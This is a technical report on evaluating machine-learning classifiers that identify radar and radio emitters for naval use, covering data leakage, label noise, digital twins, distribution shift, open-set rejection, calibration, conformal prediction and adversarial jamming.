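Restarting the radios can lower accuracy even when the channel is stable. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, connected six transmitters to a receiver by cable, which removed the changing path through the air. Accuracy was close to 100 percent until they switched the radios off and on between collecting the training data and the test data, and then it dropped to about 50 percent. In a more realistic wireless trial, converting the raw samples into images before training raised accuracy from about 45 to 85 percent. Radar crews switch their sets off and on all the time, and a test that uses one unbroken transmission doesn't cover this.

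Two recent experiments used the same six Wi-Fi transmitters from the public WiSig collection, and together they suggest that an unfamiliar receiver can reduce accuracy more than an unfamiliar day. In *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025), ordinary training gave 60 to 77 percent accuracy on receivers absent from the training data, even on the same day, compared with 17 percent for guessing. The paper's method, DRIFT, divides what the network learns into a transmitter part and a receiver part, and penalises the network if the transmitter part reveals which receiver made the recording. This raised accuracy to between 69 and 81 percent. On later days, with unseen receivers, DRIFT scored between 65 and 82 percent, and it generally did better when more receivers had contributed training data.

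*Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a test in which all 12 receivers appeared in both the training and the test data. Three networks trained on three days of recordings scored 88 to 94 percent on recordings from a fourth day, about a week later. These networks also had more varied training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is still a reason to worry if a navy trains a model on recordings from patrol aircraft and then installs it on a frigate.

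A few labelled signals from the new receiver can restore much of the lost accuracy. In *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), training the network beforehand on other data raised accuracy on one receiver from 70.6 to 86.3 percent, given 20 packets from each pairing of device and receiver. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) reports that, also after a little adaptation, accuracy was 81.5 percent on the same day and 81.3 percent on another day. But a navy can only do this with emitters it can record at will, which means its own radars and perhaps some commercial ones, not an enemy's.

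If each emitter was recorded in only one session, no split into training and test data can show whether a model learned to recognize the emitter or the session. Han (2026), in *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, examined recordings of 122 Wi-Fi radios of the same model, one session per radio. Telling all the radios apart takes about 6.9 bits of information, and Han found at least 3.3 bits in the signals, but could not establish how much of that came from the radios rather than the sessions. A navy that has recorded a particular seeker only once has the same problem.

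White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, describe a data collection that avoids it. They transmitted radar-like pulses from 12 software-defined radios of the same batch and recorded every radio in three sessions, through four receiver channels with different antennas and amplifiers. One session took place a day later, and for another they heated the radios on a 70 °C hot plate. Their best network reached a macro-F1 above 0.98 when the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise. At ten times the noise it scored 0.57 or 0.71, depending on the waveform, and at equal strength it did little better than chance. All these scores come from one session and one receiver channel. White and colleagues left tests across days, channels and temperatures to later work, so the 0.98 is not yet evidence of how well the network would perform on another day or on a radar outside an echo-free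 room.

In most of these experiments, a network had to tell apart radios of the same make by their tiny flaws. The *Merrow*'s tool has an easier job, because radars of different types differ in frequency, pulse width and pulse gaps. It should therefore lose less accuracy when the day or receiver changes, but how much less needs to be measured, since Shulman's two drones were also different models and the classifier's accuracy still fell to chance.

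### Wrong labels

Label noise means wrong labels in the data. Weak signals, analysts' mistakes, faults in automated collection and enemy deception can all cause it. In *SEI-SHIELD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how it affects a classifier. They took recordings of 16 radios from the ORACLE collection and four from the POWDER collection, replaced between 0 and 60 percent of the training labels at random, and kept the test labels correct.

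Their remedy, SEI-SHIELD, works in four steps:

1. A network learns to represent signals without using any labels. It sees two altered copies of the same signal and learns to place them close together.
2. The software finds each signal's 20 nearest neighbours and discards the signal, for the time being, if fewer than 40 percent of them share its label.
3. Over three rounds, it restores discarded signals whose labels agree with a classifier trained on the remaining ones, provided the classifier is confident enough.
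4. A final classifier learns from what is left.

| Wrong training labels | ORACLE, ordinary training | ORACLE, SEI-SHIELD | POWDER, ordinary training | POWDER, SEI-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.7% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 78.3% | 95.5% | 86.9% | 96.8% |
| 30% | 77.2% | 91.3% | 77.6% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 41.9% | 55.4% | 40.3% | 78.6% |

With ordinary training, mislabeling 10 percent of the samples lowered accuracy on ORACLE by 21 points. SEI-SHIELD prevented most of that loss, scoring 95.5 percent, but was slightly less accurate than ordinary training when the labels were clean. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that trains the network toward less than full confidence in every label, matched that 95.5 percent at the same noise level. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so small differences mean little. On POWDER, ordinary training even did better with 60 percent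 of its labels wrong than with 50 percent. The samples were also split at random, with no stated separation by recording, so leakage between training and test data may have raised all the scores.

The bigger difficulty is that analysts don't make mistakes at random. Suppose the *Merrow*'s navy has 100 signals from a seeker, and analysts labelled 30 of them as a coastal radar because both emitters operate near the same port. If the 30 resemble one another, each has neighbours with the same wrong label, and a neighbourhood check can pass them all. If the test labels contain the same mistake, a model that repeats it scores 100 percent, while a model that identifies every signal correctly scores 70. Only evidence from outside the collection can expose the mistake, such as readings from a second sensor or a record of where a known ship was at the time.

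### Simulated signals and simulated receivers

When recordings are scarce, engineers generate signals. They can do this entirely in software, feed generated signals into real receiver hardware (hardware-in-the-loop testing), or build a digital twin, a software copy of the receiver that they update to match the real one.

| Method | What it reproduces | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | Any listed radar, rare modes, dense traffic, and labels that are certain | Real echoes and interference, and whatever intelligence has wrong about the enemy's radar |
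| Hardware in the loop | The receiver's real electronics, including their noise and distortion | The antenna, in some set-ups, and the real path through the air; tests cannot run faster than real time |
| Digital twin | The receiver's digital processing, often faster than real time | Much of the analogue electronics between antenna and processor, which engineers find hard to model |

The table draws on Zurn and Arndt, who recommend a hybrid approach in which engineers train a component on the digital twin, where they can run huge numbers of signals, and then check it on real hardware. The twin is weakest at reproducing analogue electronics, because amplifiers, filters and mixers add noise, harmonics and ringing. If the twin leaves out these effects, the model may learn from signals cleaner than any it will receive at sea. Engineers can add artificial distortion to the generated signals, though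 Zurn and Arndt expect this to cause other problems. They also report that some specialists would rather spend the money on operational tests. In 2022 only about 7 percent of the programmes that DOT&E oversaw had a digital twin or planned one, and none had used one for operational testing.

Mixing real and simulated data can also cause leakage. A navy is likely to have many recordings of ferries and few of missile seekers. If its developer simulates the seekers but uses real recordings of the ferries, the model may learn to treat clean, artificial signals as threats. It would then do very well on a test set made the same way but might miss a real seeker. A tester can look for this by training a simple classifier to separate simulated signals from recorded signals of the same type. If the classifier succeeds easily, the developer's model could be using the same difference. Testers need to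 know which data are real and which are synthetic to run this check, and the manual requires test plans to state this.

To find out whether simulated results hold for a real receiver, testers need a flight or voyage on an open-air range. They record the signals at the receiver's input, along with the position of the aircraft or ship and the state of each transmitter, and then replay the recording through the twin. Suppose they do this with 500 signals. The twin and the real receiver both identify 430 correctly and both get 15 wrong. Only the twin is right on another 50, and only the receiver is right on the remaining 5. The twin's accuracy is 96 percent and the receiver's is 87, so the twin overstates the tool's accuracy by nine points. If most of the 50 are weak signals, the twin's model of receiver noise is the first thing to check. Comparing the two systems' internal measurements of each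 pulse can then show where they diverge.

Such a comparison tests the twin's copy of the receiver but not its simulated enemy, because the range transmits an imitation built from much the same intelligence as the software model. A twin can match the real receiver on all 500 signals and still contain a wrong guess about a seeker's wartime mode.

### The checks in order

The process starts with the data card, which the manual requires. The card describes where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it. This check comes first because later ones depend on it. For example, nobody can split recordings by day if the dates are missing.

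| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the data card and trace a sample of recordings to their source | Recordings lack a date, place or receiver, or nobody can give the reason for a label |
| 2. Count the sessions and receivers for each emitter type | A type appears in one session only, or threats and harmless emitters come from different receivers |
| 3. Compare a sample of labels with outside evidence | Errors cluster in one pair of types, or every label rests on the same source |
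| 4. Retrain the model with whole recordings, days and receivers held out in turn | The score falls far below the score on a random split |
| 5. Separate simulated signals from recorded ones | A simple classifier tells them apart, or every example of some threat is simulated |
| 6. Replay range recordings through the twin and the real receiver | The twin is often right where the receiver is wrong |
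| 7. Establish who has held the independent test set and what is in it | The developer has had access, or the set contains nothing unlike the training data |

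## Forecasting performance in conditions that were not tested

Even a well-kept independent test set holds a limited number of signals, received in conditions that somebody chose. A forecast for other conditions combines what can be calculated from the test results with assumptions about what will be different.

Suppose the *Merrow*'s tool identifies 100 test signals without an error. Its true error rate could still be 2 percent, because a tool with that rate would make no errors in 100 independent trials about 13 percent of the time. The probability that a tool with error rate *e* makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5 percent and solving for *e* gives the 95 percent upper bound, which is about 3/*n*, or 3 percent for 100 trials. A tool with a higher error rate would have more than a 95 percent chance of making at least one error in 100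 trials.

| To show an error rate below | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed if one error occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testers have to set the number of trials and the number of permitted errors before testing starts. If they keep adding trials until the results look good, the bound on the error rate no longer holds. The trials must also be independent. The 800 segments in Shulman's simulation were cut from only 16 recordings, so a perfect score on them might be little more evidence than 16 independent trials without an error. That would put the bound at 17 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for 800 independent trials.

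A navy usually wants a figure for each condition as well as an average. Five kinds of jamming, four signal densities and three terrains make 60 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 percent in each one takes 60 × 299 = 17,940 trials without an error. At ten minutes a trial on an open-air range, that is about 125 days of testing around the clock. Even a tool with a true error rate of 0.1 percent in every condition would have a 26 percent chance of at least one error in any set of 299 trials, so it would probably fail in about 15 of the 60 conditions.

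Testers can reduce the number of trials by spreading 299 of them over all 60 conditions, about five in each. If there are no errors, the average error rate for that mix is below 1 percent, but five error-free trials in one condition show only that the error rate there is below 45 percent. Testers can also reduce testing by assuming that the effects of jamming, density and terrain add up, which leaves 10 numbers to estimate instead of 60. This assumption fails when two of these factors interact, for example when a jammer does little harm in light traffic but makes the pulse sorter fail in a crowded strait.

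The bound applies only to future signals that come from the same mix as the test signals, however many trials the testers run. For example, 18,000 trials in the open ocean do not by themselves prove anything about how the system will perform in a fjord.

### When the setting changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It can be a change in how often each type of emitter appears, in what its signals look like at the receiver, or in what a given signal means. The earlier experiments with new days and new receivers measured how much performance fell after such a shift had happened, but a forecaster needs a limit on that drop in advance.

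The best-known limit comes from Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to a classifier with two answers, such as "threat" and "harmless". In words, the error rate in use is at most the error rate in the test, plus a distance between the two settings, plus the error that even the best single rule would make across both. In symbols,

ε_use(*h*) ≤ ε_test(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

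where *h* is the classifier. To find ½*d*, take any two rules of the same kind as *h* and compare how often they disagree in the test setting and in use. The largest possible change in that frequency is ½*d*. The last term, λ, belongs to the rule *h** that has the lowest total error in the two settings. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines it as that rule's error rate in one setting plus its error rate in the other.

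In use, *h* can be wrong only where *h** is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½*d* more often in use than in the test, where they could disagree only if at least one of them was wrong. Adding these error rates and ½*d* gives the bound.

If the test error is 3 percent, ½*d* is 15 percent and λ is 4 percent, the error rate in use is at most 22 percent. It could still be 3 percent, because the formula gives only a worst case. For a flexible neural network, the distance *d* can be so large that the bound exceeds 100 percent and is useless to the navy.

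Engineers can use unlabelled signals to estimate the distance between the test setting and the new one. A common shortcut is to train a second classifier to tell signals from the two settings apart. The more accurate it is, the greater the estimated distance. But engineers cannot measure λ without labels from the new setting, because λ depends on which answers are correct there.

We therefore have to assume that λ is small, meaning that some single rule performs well in both settings, and Ben-David and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Suppose a tenth of the signals in the *Merrow*'s test came from a commercial navigation radar that only ferries carried. In wartime the ferries stay in port, and enemy missile boats carrying the same radar produce the same number of signals. The signals haven't changed, so the distance is zero. But no rule that uses only the signal can label that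 radar correctly in both settings, so λ is at least 10 percent. A tool with a 3 percent error rate in the test could now have one of 13 percent. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also makes the general point that a distance of zero may not be enough.

This also limits the popular remedy of training the network to represent signals from both settings alike. The training penalty in DRIFT, the method for unfamiliar receivers, works this way. It shrinks the distance between the settings, but it may also erase differences that the classifier needs. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* notes that people often assume λ is tiny, and cites an experiment in which a network trained this way had a much higher λ than an ordinary pre-trained one.

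### Emitters that are on no list

The bound assumes that the same answers remain available in both settings, which fails when an unknown emitter appears. In *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors*, Krasnov, Milosheski and colleagues (2025) distinguish closed-set identification, which assumes every signal comes from a known emitter, from open-set detection, which allows for new ones. Most of the work they reviewed was closed-set.

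When a closed-set classifier gives a new emitter a known name, it may do so with high confidence. Suppose a network knows three types and gives a signal raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The usual formula, called softmax, turns each score *s* into e^*s* and divides by the total:

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 94 percent

The percentage depends only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also produce 94 percent, even though they might mean that the signal resembles none of the three types. The figure is the network's confidence in one listed type over the others, assuming that one of them is correct.

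The effect on a forecast depends on how many signals come from unknown emitters. Let *u* be that share. Then

overall error = (1 − *u*) × error on known types + *u* × error on unknown types

If the tool misidentifies 2 percent of signals from known emitter types, gives a known name to 70 percent of signals from unknown types, and 15 percent of all signals come from unknown types, its overall error rate is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 70 = 12.2 percent. Unknown types cause 86 percent of those errors. Halving the error rate on unknown types would lower the total to 7 percent, compared with 11.4 percent from halving the rate on known types. Another year spent improving accuracy on known types may therefore hardly change how the tool performs at sea.

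### Rejecting unfamiliar signals

The direct remedy is to let the tool answer "unknown". *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which deals with drones, describes a simple version. A network turns each signal into a list of numbers, *z*. For each known type *k*, engineers calculate the average list μ_k and a matrix Σ_k that describes how the examples spread around it. The distance from a new signal to that type is

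*d*_k(*z*) = √[(*z* − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (*z* − μ_k)]

which counts a deviation as large if the type's own examples seldom deviate in that direction. The cutoff for each type is the average distance of its own examples plus three standard deviations. If those distances average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cutoff is 3.5. A signal at distance 3.1 from its nearest type gets that type's name, and one at 4.2 becomes "unknown".

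A cutoff set from known signals controls how many familiar signals the tool rejects, but not how many unknown emitters it catches, because that depends on emitters nobody has recorded yet. Hazan, Paryanti and Shlezinger (2026), in *From Identification to Discovery*, set their threshold from known devices alone, so that the system needs no examples of devices it may meet only after deployment. Krasnov and colleagues mark a signal as unknown if it lies further from its nearest cluster than 95 percent of that cluster's training signals. By design, this rejects about 5 percent of familiar signals if they resemble the training data.

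Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, measured how well a system rejects unknown radios as signals weaken. They trained a network on signals from ten small LoRa radios, five each of two models, placed one metre from the receiver, and added simulated noise and echoes. A second part of the network learned to compress and rebuild the features of known radios. The system rejected a new signal when this part rebuilt its features badly. They tested five unknown radios from four locations in and around a lecture theatre.

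The main measure, the AUC, is the probability that the system rates a signal from an unknown radio as more unusual than one from a known radio. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Signal strength relative to noise | Accuracy on the ten known radios | AUC for the five unknown radios |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 times | 100% | 0.985 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 times | 99.1% | 0.812 to 0.991 |
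| 100 to 1,000 times | 91.1% | 0.725 to 0.915 |
| 10 to 100 times | 66.3% | 0.557 to 0.701 |

Unknown radios were generally harder to reject when they were the same model as the known ones. When signals were 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the AUCs for these radios were about 0.73, compared with at least 0.84 for the other three unknown radios. For one same-model radio, the threshold that made the two error rates equal rejected a third of the known signals and accepted a third of the unknown ones. The military equivalent would be a new variant of a familiar seeker, which is one of the more likely surprises.

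A rival method's results in the same experiment show why testing with one unknown radio is not enough. At the location with the strongest signals, the method separated one unknown radio from the known ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1. For another unknown radio its AUC was 0.152, far worse than guessing, because it usually scored that radio as more familiar than the known ones. A tester who had tried only the first radio would have forecast near-perfect rejection of unknown radios.

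The *Merrow*'s tool has the easier task of recognising types, so it should tolerate more noise than this. But its task statement covers jamming noise up to ten times as strong as the signal, and every signal in the table was at least ten times as strong as the noise. These results give no basis for a forecast under that much jamming.

The content of the signals can also affect performance. Krasnov and colleagues compared a collection in which six transmitters sent the same message with one in which 16 transmitters sent different messages. The task was much harder with different messages, because two messages differ far more than two transmitters' hardware flaws do. Replacing the raw signal with an image that shows where its samples fall, but not their order, improved the AUC by up to 20 points. The figures for the same-message collection are probably somewhat high, because the test signals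 came from the same days as the training signals and the researchers reported results from the stage of training that scored best on the test.

A system with a high AUC can still accept unknown signals as known ones. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) describes a network trained on four days of satellite signals and tested on signals from a fifth day, along with signals from an imitation transmitter that was not in the training data. The best AUC was 0.97, yet at the chosen threshold the system accepted 14 percent of the imitation signals as real satellites. A threshold that works on one receiver may also fail on another. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* explains that a new receiver's hardware shifts both the boundaries between known types and the confidence scores used to reject unknown signals.

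A tool that rejects unknown signals can also reject signals from known types. If the *Merrow*'s tool accepted only 14 percent of unknown signals instead of 70, the overall error rate in the earlier example would fall from 12.2 to 3.8 percent. But if it also rejected another 5 percent of signals from known types, the overall rate would be about 8 percent. Some of those rejected signals would come from missile seekers, so the crew needs a procedure that doesn't treat "unknown" signals as harmless.

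### Confidence that someone can check

A tool that can't reject every unknown signal might still be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. To check whether its confidence is calibrated, a tester groups signals by confidence and counts the correct answers in each group. If a group of 200 signals has an average confidence of 95 percent, about 190 of the answers should be right. If only 150 are right, the tool is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

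In *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, Yang and Sahay (2025) tried to improve the confidence figures of neural networks that recognise modulation. They trained 15 networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights, then averaged their answers. If 12 networks give a modulation type a probability of 90 percent and three give it 20 percent, the average is 76 percent, and the disagreement is a reason for caution. They compared this ensemble with a single network and with a Bayesian network, which uses a range of possible weights instead of one fixed set. The tests used 11 modulation types in simulated signals and 24 in signals sent over the air.

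The ensemble scored best on both collections. One measure was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. For the three-type example above, the score is about 0.007 if the favoured type is correct and 1.8 if the second one is, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. The single network gave confidence above 80 percent most often, which Yang and Sahay interpreted as overconfidence. The Bayesian network often showed almost no uncertainty on signals it got wrong.

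These results support using ensembles, but they don't show that a commander can take "76 percent" literally. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model can get a better score without having better calibrated confidence. Frequent high confidence is overconfidence only if the answers are wrong too often. Yang and Sahay's intervals measure how precisely the engineers know the average answer of networks like those in the ensemble, and that average can be wrong. In the example with 15 networks, a 95 percent interval would run from about 61 to 91 percent. With 60 networks split the same way, it would be half as wide, without any new information about the signal.

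All 15 networks in the ensemble may also give the same wrong answer for a new emitter, because they learned from the same data and the same list of types. Adding more networks won't fix this. Yang and Sahay's only test on unfamiliar data used known modulations with small changes calculated to mislead a network. The ensemble kept more of its accuracy than the other two, but the test included no new modulation type.

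### Answer sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier. Suppose a navy wants the set to contain the right type at least 90 percent of the time. Its engineers take 99 labelled signals that the network hasn't trained on. For each signal, they subtract the probability that the network gave the correct type from one. They sort the 99 resulting scores and take the 90th smallest. If it is 0.8, the tool lists every type that the network gives a probability of at least 0.2.

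For the signal with scores of 0.55 for a missile radar and 0.45 for a ferry's navigation radar, the set would contain both. That is more useful to an officer than "missile radar" alone, because it shows that the signal might come from a ferry.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new signal and the 99 earlier ones were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new signal's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of falling in the lowest 90. This holds for any network, even a badly calibrated one. It does not hold if, for example, the 99 signals come from a calm week in June and the new one comes from a jammed strait in November, because those signals are not exchangeable.

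*PhyCal* (November 2026) applies the method to modulation and states that a change in the channel invalidates the usual guarantee. To correct for this, engineers create eight simulated versions of the original signals, each with a different channel effect, and estimate which blend of the eight best matches the new, unlabelled signals. They then set the threshold for that blend. A new channel unlike any blend of the eight would presumably still invalidate the guarantee.

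In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) tried another repair, which uses the classifier's own answers on new data in place of the missing labels. In tests on images, it reduced the loss of coverage, but the answer sets grew. A set that lists 20 of the *Merrow*'s 40 radar types may well contain the right one, but it does little to help the officer decide what to do.

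The guarantee is also an average over all signals, so on the *Merrow*'s watch the sets could omit the right type for all 10 threats and still be correct 99 percent of the time. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each threat type separately, but they then need at least 9 labelled recordings of each type for a 90 percent guarantee, 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent. A navy may not have 99 independent recordings of a rare seeker. For an unknown emitter, no set can contain the right answer, because the emitter's type is not on the list from which the sets are drawn.

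### Estimating errors without labels

When a ship reaches new waters, nobody aboard has correct labels for the signals it receives. A method for estimating the error rate from the tool's own output would let a command update its forecast on the spot, and could help with monitoring after fielding. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes such a method. Its detector looks for the echoes of objects at sea and doesn't identify other people's radars, but the forecasting problem is similar.

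Engineers can estimate the detector's error rate in new conditions from its average confidence. If its answers average 95 percent confidence, the estimated error rate is 5 percent. This method fails when rough seas make the detector confidently wrong. An improved version uses the share of answers that fall below a confidence threshold as the estimate. Engineers choose the threshold so that this share matches the error rate on the original data. This version also assumes that the relationship between confidence and error stays the same.

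Zang and colleagues instead compare the detector's output with the proportions of each class in the training data. Suppose 10 percent of the training examples were targets and 90 percent were clutter, meaning echoes from the sea. In a new hour, the detector reports targets in 30 percent of cases and assigns full confidence to every answer. Its average confidence would then give an estimated error rate of zero. But if the true share of targets is still 10 percent, at least 20 percent of the answers must be wrong. The method estimates the error rate as the smallest amount of probability that would have to move between classes to restore the original proportions. A refined version counts the answers that need a large correction, so that a few extreme ones don't distort the result.

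Zang and colleagues tested the methods on 71 radar recordings made over three days in November 2022 at Yantai, on the Chinese coast. The recordings were made once an hour, lasted about a minute each, and covered seas from slight to rough. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated object. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on a single hour's recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70, for 560 estimates in all. They then checked the estimates against the true labels. In the averages below, rare hours with high error rates count as much as the many hours with low ones.

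| Average gap between estimated and true error rate, in percentage points | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Thresholded confidence (better version) | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Comparison of proportions | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Comparison of proportions, refined | 2.2 | 6.2 |

When the detector was failing badly, the confidence methods were least accurate and usually underestimated its errors. A captain who relied on them would have been reassured just when the detector needed attention. The new estimates were much more accurate, but their errors nearly tripled when the number of classes rose from two to five. The *Merrow*'s tool has 40 types plus "unknown", and nobody has tested the estimates with that many classes.

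The method depends on the proportions of the classes staying about the same, which is reasonable for buoys in changing weather. If a fleet arrives and the true share of targets rises from 10 to 30 percent, the method would estimate a 20 percent error rate for a perfect detector. It can also underestimate errors, which is more dangerous. A detector that missed every target and reported an equal number of false ones would keep the proportions at 10 and 90, so the estimated error rate would be zero while the true rate was 20 percent. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that errors which preserve the proportions may go unseen, and that unlabelled data and a model's outputs generally can't determine its true performance without some further assumption. The proportions may stay stable for weeks on an ordinary patrol, but the outbreak of war would change the mix of emitters overnight.

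### Can anyone forecast performance in war?

A sceptic could conclude that nobody can forecast performance in untested conditions. Each remedy assumes that something stays the same, such as the channel, the link between confidence and error, or the share of threats, and an enemy may change all of them at once. A bridge engineer can use past storms to forecast the load on a bridge because the wind doesn't respond to the design, but an enemy may choose whatever conditions the testers left out. Labels that could expose a bad forecast arrive only after the fighting has begun, if they arrive at all.

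This is a strong case against a single figure for "accuracy in war". Such a figure would be an average over possible conditions:

expected error = sum over all conditions *c* of P(*c*) × error(*c*)

Tests can measure error(*c*), the system's error in condition *c*, for the conditions they cover. P(*c*), the chance that the enemy will create condition *c*, remains an intelligence judgement however many trials are run.

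But a forecast can leave out P(*c*) and state the error rate that will follow if certain conditions hold. With the earlier figures of 2 percent error on known types and 70 percent on unknown ones, the overall error rate stays below 10 percent as long as unknown emitters send less than about 12 percent of the signals. A commander can use that forecast without knowing what the enemy plans, and an analyst can later check whether it was right. The sceptic's argument doesn't apply to such forecasts, provided the tests covered the stated conditions.

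It is harder to know at sea whether the conditions hold. The crew can measure signal density and often jamming strength, but they can't count unknown emitters directly. Suppose the tool normally marks 5 percent of familiar signals as "unknown" and now marks 20 percent of all signals that way. If it catches 86 percent of unknown emitters, they account for about 19 percent of the signals. If it catches only 30 percent, they account for 60 percent. Both figures are above the 12 percent limit, so the crew should stop relying on the forecast. But a modest rise might not show whether the limit had been passed, and a new emitter that the tool mistakes for a familiar one wouldn't add to the count.

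Defenders of these tools also reply, correctly, that human operators are hard to forecast. An operator who gets through 20 realistic exercises without a mistake has shown an error rate below about 14 percent, and few navies could put one person through the 299 exercises needed to show 1 percent. Practice and fatigue would also change the operator's performance over that many exercises. The trials aboard the *Bainbridge* couldn't separate what the operators did from the help they got from the test team. Requiring a forecast of wartime performance only of software would hold it to a standard that the existing crew has never met.

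A navy should compare the tool with the operators it would assist or replace, in the same conditions, but this comparison doesn't make the tool's own forecast any better. Software errors are also more likely to be shared across a fleet. Ten operators on ten frigates have different training and habits, so they are unlikely all to misread a new missile seeker in the same way, while ten copies of version 3.2 may all misidentify it in the same way at the same time. Both fleets could have an average error rate of 5 percent, but the fleet that relies on the software has a small chance of losing its warning on every ship at once.

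A navy can also measure how good its forecasters are. Before testers try the tool in new terrain or against a new kind of jamming, the forecasters write down a range that they are 90 percent confident will contain its error rate. Of 20 such ranges, about 18 should contain the measured rate. If only 11 do, the forecasters are overconfident, and the navy should widen their ranges for the conditions it can't test. This record will still somewhat overstate how well they can forecast the tool's performance against an enemy's surprises, because the navy's own testers chose all the conditions.

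## Testing against an opponent who tries to mislead the model

An enemy, unlike the weather, can watch how a ship reacts to different signals, work out which ones the ship's software handles worst, and send more of those.

Suppose the *Merrow*'s navy has to choose between two classifiers. Classifier A finds most threats despite noise jamming but often fails when the enemy makes a threat look like a harmless radar. Classifier B handles imitation better than A but noise worse. In past encounters, the enemy used noise 90 percent of the time and imitation 10 percent.

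| Share of threats missed (illustrative) | Enemy uses noise | Enemy imitates a harmless radar | Average on past signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 4% | 60% | 9.6% |
| Classifier B | 20% | 10% | 19% |

Classifier A looks twice as good as B on past signals, but the 90 to 10 split in those signals comes from before the enemy had met A. Once the enemy learns that A does badly against imitation, it can use imitation every time, and A will miss 60 percent of threats. B will miss at most 20 percent. The navy could do slightly better than using B alone by picking a classifier at random before each watch, with a 15 percent chance of picking A. It would then miss about 17.5 percent on average whatever the enemy did, as long as the enemy couldn't tell which classifier was running.

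An average over past conditions is therefore a poor forecast against an informed opponent. The figure to look at instead is

worst-case error = the largest error(*c*) among all conditions *c* that the opponent can create

Nobody can list all those conditions, so the largest error testers find is a lower limit on the worst case. A real enemy will usually do less damage than the worst case, because it has limited equipment and incomplete knowledge of the ship.

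### Jamming and decoys

Noise jamming makes a tool miss emitters, report them late or spread its confidence over several emitter types. The crew can usually tell that they are being jammed, because the noise level rises and familiar emitters disappear from the screen.

A decoy that imitates another emitter is harder to notice because the tool shows a confident label, as it normally would. The crew can discover that the label is misleading only by checking another source, such as a camera that shows nothing on that bearing. Suppose an enemy transmits 20 imitation missile-seeker signals during the *Merrow*'s calm watch. The tool raises alarms for 95 percent of seeker signals, so it will raise about 19 more alarms, and the share of alarms that are real will fall from 24 to 16 percent. The crew couldn't predict this drop from the tool's 3 percent false alarm rate, because the testers measured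 that rate on harmless signals that nobody had designed to look dangerous.

The tool named the waveform correctly, so a test that scores only the name would count all 19 alarms as successes. Testers should instead score the output against what was really there. If the copy is perfect, the tool can't detect it from the signal alone, and detecting it requires a second sensor or a check on how the supposed missile moves.

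In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a network that recognises aircraft from a radar's range profile, which records how strongly each part of the aircraft reflects the pulse. They tested it against noise, jamming and false echoes together. In software, they added noise and one to four kinds of jamming to simulated echoes from 12 types of aircraft. The network separates the aircraft's part of the signal from the jammer's before identifying either. It identified 94 percent of the aircraft correctly on average, compared with 86 percent for the best competing method. When the noise and the jamming each had ten times the energy of the aircraft's echo, it still identified about 76 percent correctly.

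That is a good result against familiar jamming, but the training and test signals contained the same four kinds. Zhao and colleagues withheld three types of aircraft in a separate test, to see whether the network could reject them as unknown, but they never withheld a kind of jamming. Training on three kinds and testing on the fourth would have better resembled facing an enemy who adapts. The paper also doesn't report accuracy without jamming, so we can't tell how much the jamming reduced it.

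### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The model often gives the wrong label with high confidence, and there is no rise in noise to warn the crew. The error might show up when the learned model's output differs from the threat library, or when two models of different designs give different outputs.

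Tests with random noise don't show how well a model withstands an opponent who tries to mislead it. A signal of 256 samples, with two numbers per sample, can change in 512 independent directions. Random noise spreads its power over all of them, so only about 1/512 of the power falls in the direction that most affects the model's answer. An opponent who knows that direction can put all the power there. If the model's score is a simple weighted sum of the 512 numbers, this moves the score about 23 times (the square root of 512) as far as random noise of the same power typically would.

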